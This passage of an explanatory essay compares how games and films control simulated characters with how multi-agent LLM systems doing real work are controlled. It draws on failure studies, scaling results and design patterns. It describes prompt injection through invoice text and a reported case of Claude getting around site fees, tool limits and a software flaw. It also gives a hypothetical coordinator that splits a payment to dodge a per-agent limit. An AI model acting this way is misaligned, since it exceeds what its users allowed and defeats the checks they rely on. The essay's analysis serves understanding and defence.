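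Language-model agents can have the same weakness. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict a customer's next action from the first part of a real shopping session. The best model given only instructions matched 11.9 per cent of the actions, and one trained on shopping data matched 17.3 per cent. The models are now old, and the test is strict, because a shopper could sensibly click on many things. Such errors matter little for a baker in a game, who doesn't have to copy any particular person, but they matter more to a company that relies on simulated customers to test its website because they seem believable.

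### Freedom and structure in stories led by people

Either the player or the director decides each step of a story. If freedom means the share of steps each one decides, more freedom for one leaves less for the other, but one can feel freer without the other feeling less free.

Fisher, Siler and Ware (2025), in *Structure, Agency, and Improvisation in Human-Led Digital Interactive Narrative Exercises*, paired students anonymously in a text game about a stolen crown. One student played an adventurer while the other was the game master, who controlled all the other characters and could make attacks and thefts fail. They communicated only through their actions in the game. During play, both rated how well the story hung together and how free they felt to influence it.

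Over 30 sessions, players who found the story better structured also felt freer, with a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation for game masters was 0.86. Players' ratings had no clear connection with their game masters' ratings.

This is good evidence that people don't experience structure and freedom as opposites. It doesn't show that adding structure makes them feel free, because a player who enjoys a session may give high marks for everything. The study also had only 25 students, all from one course.

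Individual sessions show that a player's feeling of freedom can differ greatly from any count of accepted actions. One player made only one journey and still reported feeling free. Another killed every other character, collected every item and took the throne, then gave the lowest possible rating for freedom. Characters had earlier undone his progress towards returning the crown twice, and Fisher and colleagues think he had lost his reason to play. Players who were locked up or had an action refused often recovered quickly once they had another way forward.

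A director may therefore do more harm by ignoring what a player is trying to achieve than by refusing a single action. Limits can even increase freedom, if freedom is measured by the share of acts that characters start themselves. That share rose for Kotoko's characters once the game limited their replies.

### Repeated runs and recordings

Average scores say little about rare disasters, and since a developer can't check every joint choice, she has to sample. If a failure happens in a fraction p of runs, the number of runs she needs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once is about

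n = 3 / p

A developer needs about 300 runs to catch a failure that happens once in 100 runs, and about 3,000 to catch one that happens once in 1,000. If 100,000 people then play the game, the rarer failure will still happen to about 100 of them. A single run of Smallville took days and cost thousands of dollars, so the developer of a similar town has to choose runs more carefully. She can start many short runs at a risky moment, such as when the bread has just run out.

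When a run goes wrong, she needs to see it again. An ordinary simulation generates all its random choices from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed normally reproduces the same run. With a language model, it is safer to also record the model's answers and feed them back in during the replay. But the recording stops being useful when a correction changes the story. If the baker now refuses to sell the loaf, the carter's recorded thanks no longer make sense, and the model has to produce a new answer.

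Lee and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by pairing their runs. The same pedestrians arrive at the same times in both runs, and the first third of each run is identical. The program then applies the user's instruction in only one run, so the instruction causes most of the later difference. The same design would suit a town of agents, although two runs with a language model might diverge even without the instruction.

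Automated players can produce many runs with little effort, but they find only the problems that their own style of play causes. When Ma and colleagues replaced their difficult player with a cooperative one, the average story lasted twice as long. *Elsewise* (2026) explains that when players can type anything and a model writes the reply, the author no longer knows what players might do or what text they will see, and so can't just list the cases to test.

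### What developers say about testing

*It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time* (Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann, 2020) reports interviews with 17 people who build game characters at large studios, small studios and research laboratories. Seven emphasised the designer's control. One described a colleague who struggled with characters that weigh their own options, until he realised he was trying to make them follow a script.

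Several interviewees found it hard to say what a correct result would be. One engineer used to run small automatic checks, such as whether a creature had jumped since the start, but gave them up for his current game because it was too open-ended. Another interviewee warned that professional testers may report unusual behaviour as a bug when the designer wanted it. Viewers made the opposite mistake with the film soldiers who ran for the hills, taking unintended behaviour for a sensible decision to flee.

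Some of the developers had automated narrow tasks, such as checking that creatures can find their way around. One thought large-scale automation would be a powerful solution, but said other priorities come first when a game is already in trouble. The interviews predate the current language models, and the 17 interviewees were recruited through personal contacts, so they don't represent the industry. But the problem has persisted. Mian and colleagues list the breakdown of quality assurance as one of six barriers to using language-model characters commercially.

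### The sheep of Ultima Online

The studio Origin Systems planned a living ecology for *Ultima Online*, an online role-playing game in which thousands of people shared a world. In August 1997, a month before the launch, *Has Origin Created the First True Online Game World?* (Greely, 1997) still listed a "virtual ecology" among the game's attractions, but the finished game never included it.

The popular explanation is that players were too bloodthirsty. GameTyrant's *ULTIMA ONLINE Spent 3 Years Developing A System That Was Destroyed* quotes Richard Garriott, the series' creator, recalling that the nearest player killed and skinned every animal as soon as it appeared. Ultima Codex's *Pimps and Dragons* (2014) quotes the producer Starr Long saying something similar.

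Raph Koster, the lead designer, disputes this in *Did players destroy the UO ecology?* and blames hoarding. A central bank held a fixed stock of each resource. A new sheep took wool from the bank, and the wool returned only when it was destroyed. *UO's resource system, part 2* explains that once the bank ran out of a resource, nothing that contained it could appear. Players killed sheep and made huge numbers of shirts, because each one improved their tailoring skill. They then kept the shirts or sold them very slowly, so the bank ran out of wool and the world ran out of sheep.

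To use invented numbers, suppose the bank starts with enough wool for 1,000 sheep, and a shirt uses the wool of one sheep. If 200 players each put five shirts in a chest, there are no sheep left. Garriott's explanation suggests replacing the animals faster, but that wouldn't have worked once the bank was empty. Both accounts begin with players killing a lot of sheep, but Koster's is more convincing because he designed the system and can say how it failed. He also has a design to defend, however.

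No player broke a rule. The total amount of wool in the bank, on the sheep and in the shirts stayed constant, so an automatic check of that total would always have passed. A useful check would have tracked the amount left in the bank over several weeks.

The animals' behaviour had a separate problem. Each creature had to search its surroundings for what it needed and then find a path to it. Koster says the team switched this off because it took too much computing.

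According to Koster, the ecology ran in the alpha test, and the team removed it during the later beta test. Testing with real players therefore exposed a fault that two years of design work had missed. An automated player that made shirts all day and kept them could have exposed it earlier, but only if somebody at Origin had guessed that people would hoard hundreds of shirts.

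## What carries over to agents that do real work

Origin Systems was able to remove the broken ecology from *Ultima Online* before the game went on sale, so the mistake did not harm the public. Groups of generative agents now write software, do research and act on the web, where their mistakes can affect people who never agreed to take part in a test. These agents work much like the characters in Smallville, so the control techniques used in games and films have close counterparts for them. However, several of those techniques rely on conditions that exist only in entertainment.

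### Five differences

Suppose the baker in the village with one loaf is a real shopkeeper with three agents, one that buys flour, one that answers customers, and one that pays invoices.

Some of their actions can't be undone. If the first agent orders ten tonnes of flour instead of one, the supplier may refuse to take it back. This makes controls that act after the event much less useful. A story director can let the skooma dealer die and plan a new plot around his death, but replanning can't recover money sent to a fraudster. A film studio can also run a battle five times and keep the best version, but an agent can't choose among orders in the same way, because each order it places is a real purchase.

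Usually nobody approves the work before it takes effect, either. Massive's animators saw their soldiers deserting and then changed a weight. The baker would also discover a wrong priority by seeing his agents act on it, but by then they would have harmed his customers. He could approve every act himself, but if the agents perform 1,000 acts a day and he spends 30 seconds on each, that will take him more than eight hours.

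Open-ended tools do the most to weaken a list of permitted actions. Each entry on a Sim's list allows one action, but an agent at work often has a tool that can run any program or open any web page. Its list may contain only two such tools, yet they cover nearly everything a person can do with a computer.

Other people's agents may also join in. The baker can't write the rules for his supplier's agent or have a director give it orders, but his own agents still have to read what it sends. A language model can't reliably tell instructions from the material it is working on, so a line such as "pay at once" in an invoice may work as a command. This weakens priorities, because outsiders can add their own. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite tests by Nasr and others in which attacks got past 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. They also cite the programmer Simon Willison,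 who argues that an agent is unsafe if it has private data, reads text from strangers and can send messages out. He recommends removing one of the three.

Finally, agents that do real work have to be correct as well as convincing, so behaviour that suits a game can be a fault in them. The soldier in *F.E.A.R.* who finds a door blocked and dives through the window impresses the player. An agent that splits an invoice in two because the payment is above its limit is just as persistent, but the baker it works for will object strongly. Maxis made the Sims choose at random among their best few options to keep the game interesting, but agents that handle accounts shouldn't choose that way.

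Agents that do real work are easier to control than characters in games and films in two respects. First, a program can often test whether the agents' result is right, but no program can settle whether a character seems alive. Second, a director, the program that steers the agents, can act openly. A player feels cheated when she notices a director in a game, while the baker is glad to see a program refuse a suspicious payment.

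### How groups of working agents fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied records from seven systems in which several agents share a task. One of them, ChatDev, has agents play the staff of a software company. Human experts worked through 150 records and drew up a list of 14 kinds of failure. Their agreement on the labels scored 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. The full collection has 1,642 records, and the failures in it fall into three groups:

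| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44.2% | Agents repeat steps they have already finished |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent doesn't ask for information it needs from another |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | A reviewer approves faulty work |

The agents mostly failed because their work was badly organised, and almost none of the failures resembled the crime in Emergence World. Repeated steps made up 15.7 per cent of failures, and another 12.4 per cent came from agents that didn't recognise when to stop. A ban on harmful acts would have prevented very few of these failures, because it doesn't make agents do their work properly.

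Clearer role descriptions raised ChatDev's success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and checking the finished program against the original goal raised it by 15.6 points. Such a check can catch errors that a reviewer would miss by only confirming that the program runs. A chess program, for example, can run without an error and still allow illegal moves.

Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models won't be enough, because capable individuals can still fail in a badly designed organisation. That is plausible for confused roles and missing checks, but less certain for repeating steps or failing to notice that a task is finished. A stronger model may avoid those mistakes, and the models in these systems are now old. The shares cover only failures, so they don't show how often a group succeeds.

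The list of 14 failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* helps a developer name what went wrong, but *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that she can't tell from a system's design which of them it will have. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a narrower list of communication failures, which can help developers catch them early. It also warns that someone could add superficial monitoring to an unreliable system to make it look trustworthy.

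### One agent or a team

A film battle needs an army, but a task at work may not need a team at all. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this at Google and MIT by comparing a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work alone, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator divides up the task and checks what the others produce.
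- In a decentralised team, the members debate in rounds until they reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets its members talk to each other.

Every design had the same tools, the same instructions and the same total budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. The researchers ran up to nine models from three companies on six sets of tasks, which made 260 combinations. The coordinator is the nearest thing here to a director, and its results varied enormously:

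| Tasks | Solved by one agent | Solved by a centralised team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | 0% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1% |
| Crafting objects in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50% |

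Over all six, the single agent solved 45.5 per cent on average and the centralised team 43.9 per cent.

The financial tasks split easily into parts. One agent can read a company's official filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. In crafting, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third job was necessary. Centralised teams took about 28 turns on average, compared with seven for a single agent, so they had to spread the same budget over four times as many turns.

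Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on web tasks (34.7 per cent) and office tasks (66.4 per cent). Independent agents did worst at crafting, with 17 per cent.

Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents rarely help once a single agent solves more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. The office tasks are an exception: a single agent solved 62.9 per cent, and a decentralised team did better. If the rule holds, teams will become less useful as models improve, at least for tasks of this size. But the study tested models from 2025, and its software and command-line results rest on only 20 tasks per combination, so differences of a few points there mean little.

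### What the error figures mean

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures, based on an analysis of the text the agents produced, estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, but the number of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. In the researchers' statistical model, error amplification had no clear effect on success once they controlled for the other measures.

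A simple calculation in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) explains why a coordinator should still help. Suppose a task has n separate parts, an agent gets each part wrong with probability p, and any surviving error spoils the result. A coordinator catches a share d of the errors. Then

chance of failure = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

A job with ten parts, each with a 5 per cent chance of error, fails 40 per cent of the time if nobody checks the work. If a coordinator catches three errors in four, the job fails 12 per cent of the time.

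The paper compares its result with the figures of 17.2 and 4.4. In this model, however, n agents can fail at most n times as often as one agent, and the teams in the main comparison had at most four members. The factor of 17.2 must therefore measure something else, as Kim and colleagues' definition confirms. The calculation also assumes that the coordinator adds no errors, but splitting up the crafting of a wall is itself a coordinator error.

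### Fixed workflows and large groups

Many developers conclude that they should give agents as little freedom as possible. They write a workflow, which is a fixed sequence of steps, and use a language model only inside the steps. The baker's workflow for invoices might read the invoice, match it to an order, pay if the two agree and otherwise call the baker. As with other kinds of scripting, the developer can test each step separately, know roughly what each run will cost, and say where a run went wrong.

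The evidence supports this side well. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites work from 2026 in which a single agent with the same tools and information often matched or beat a team at much lower cost. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a system called CaMeL, which derives the steps and the permitted flow of data from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside, so a stranger's text can't change what the agent does. CaMeL solved 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. Those seven points are a modest sacrifice for a bakery that handles other people's money, though a company without valuable secrets might prefer to get the extra tasks done.

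A developer can write a workflow only if the steps are known in advance. In research they often aren't, which is a reason to let several agents work out the steps themselves. Kim and colleagues found that this can work even without a coordinator. In financial analysis, their decentralised teams solved 60.9 per cent of the tasks, far more than a single agent and almost as many as the centralised teams.

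They also cite earlier work in which groups of five agents solved 89 per cent of the exercises in a standard programming test. Each exercise is short and requires no interaction with the outside world, so a vote can correct one agent's mistake before anything else depends on it.

Neither result shows what a very large group could do. Kim and colleagues tested teams of at most nine agents. One of the weaker models did best with seven agents, and a stronger one did best with fewer. But they held the token budget fixed to make the comparison fair, and 10,000 agents sharing 4,800 tokens would each have had less than half a token. A developer with far more money could give each agent enough tokens to work with. Kim and colleagues leave open whether such a group would organise itself usefully or be slowed down by its own messages.

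The search for a mathematical proof should suit a large group unusually well, because failed attempts do no harm and a program called a proof checker can recognise a correct proof. If each of 10,000 agents had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of finding the key step, the chance that at least one would find it would be about 63 per cent, by the same calculation as for film takes.

Now suppose that 10,000 agents are filling in forms on the web, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful that nobody can undo. The chance of at least one such act is also 63 per cent. Rare events, good or bad, become likely in a large group. Developers can therefore let a group explore freely when they can throw away its failures, but they need much tighter limits when every attempt has real effects.

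### The techniques side by side

The techniques of games and films survive the move to real work to different degrees:

| Technique | Counterpart among working agents | Evidence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Role descriptions and ranked instructions | Clearer roles raised ChatDev's success by 9.4 points (Cemri and colleagues) | An agent neglects its role, or a stranger's text changes its priorities |
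| Permitted actions | A list of tools, or steps fixed by the user's request | CaMeL solved 77% of tasks, against 84% without a defence | One general tool, such as a browser, allows almost anything |
| Director | A coordinator that divides the task and checks the parts | From +81% in finance to −50% in crafting (Kim and colleagues) | It splits work that belongs together |
| Limits on cascades | Caps on turns, messages or spending | Repeated steps and missed endings caused 28% of failures (Cemri and colleagues), which shows the need but doesn't test a cap | A cap can cut off work that is nearly done |
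| Enforced rules | Code that refuses an act before it takes effect | No crimes in the towns that blocked them (Hyland-Wood and colleagues) | The code doesn't recognise the act, or a dishonest party runs it |
| Choice among runs | Several attempts, followed by a vote, a test or a proof | Groups of five solved 89% of short programming exercises (earlier work that Kim and colleagues cite) | All the attempts share a mistake, or the test checks the wrong thing |

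Limits on cascades need the most adjustment. In Kotoko's game, ending a conversation at random after a few replies does the players little harm. A team that repairs software can't stop at a random point and hand over half a program. A spending cap still prevents a runaway bill, but a good limit for work would depend on progress. The harness could, for example, stop the agents if the number of failed tests hasn't fallen in the last ten attempts.

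Choosing among runs, by contrast, can be stronger than it was in film. A director's approval is a matter of taste, and people miss faults, as Jacka's expert missed two of his robots. A proof checker isn't subject to fatigue, but it confirms only that the proof establishes the statement it was given, so someone still has to check that this is the statement people care about.

Most work has no such checker, so developers may let the agents vote. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes a system that gets its reliability from repeated runs and consensus instead of from a better model. This works best when the runs' errors are independent. If each of five runs is right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is then wrong in fewer than 1 per cent of tasks. But copies of one model tend to misread an ambiguous request in the same way. If half of the errors are shared like this, the majority is wrong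 in about 5 per cent of tasks, however many copies vote.

Letting the agents discuss their answers can make this worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites research on agent debates in which pressure to agree silenced a correct minority. The deserters in the film battle followed their friends in much the same way. It is safer to collect the answers before the agents see each other's.

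Enforced rules carry over best, because they don't depend on the agent's goals or what it reads. When agents have different owners, it matters a great deal who enforces the rules. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that a guard program on an agent's own side protects that agent's owner, who can also switch the program off. If the supplier guards its agent this way, the baker can't tell whether the guard is running. He needs a check at the point where the supplier's actions affect him, such as a rule at his bank that only he can authorise a new payee.

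### Restrictions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which its model, Claude, acted on real websites and servers in ways it should not have. The model submitted a sensitive form in some cases and exploited a basic software flaw in others. It also got around restrictions, such as a fee for access to data or a limit on the tool it used to fetch web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

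Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effect and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. Anthropic was judging its own product, and outsiders will find its judgement hard to check because it did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request. However, it published the cases itself and informed each agency involved.

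The cases show that the ability to find a way around obstacles, prized in games, also appears where nobody wants it. A model that has learned to finish tasks looks for a way around a barrier, as the *F.E.A.R.* soldier does when a door is blocked. The cases also show that a restriction is weak if it blocks only one method. In the house where Sims could start a fire, a ban on locking occupied rooms didn't stop anyone from blocking the door with a wardrobe. A limit on a web tool can fail in the same way if it covers one route to a page and the agent finds another.

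Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This restores the film studio's main protection, since a model that misbehaves in a closed environment can't affect a real agency. The tests may become less realistic, because a copy of the web lacks some of the odd forms and broken pages where models go wrong. The change also doesn't cover Anthropic staff's use of Claude for their own work, during which some of the cases arose.

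Microsoft has proposed a rule that the model itself must fail a task rather than work around a restriction, as THE Journal explains in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). The rule is part of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft that the company opened to public comment in September 2026. The draft is 37 pages long and should guide model development from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

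Reynolds gave collision avoidance the same kind of priority over his boids' other rules. But his program applied the ranking by calculation, whereas a language model has to learn Microsoft's ranking and then apply it to situations that nobody described. It must also tell a restriction, such as a page that asks for a password, from an ordinary obstacle, such as a page that fails to load and is worth another try. If the model is too cautious, it will give up whenever something goes wrong, and the baker will have to do the work himself. When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it in training, so there are no results on how often a model would get this right.

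A rule that binds each agent may also fail to bind the team. Suppose the baker's payment agent is allowed to pay at most £500 at a time, and an invoice for £900 arrives. The agent stops and reports that it has failed. A coordinator whose job is to get invoices paid may then ask two agents to pay £450 each. Neither exceeds its limit, and each may be unaware of the other. To prevent this, the coordinator has to treat the failure as final and report it to the baker, or the bank has to limit the total that all his agents can pay one supplier in a day.
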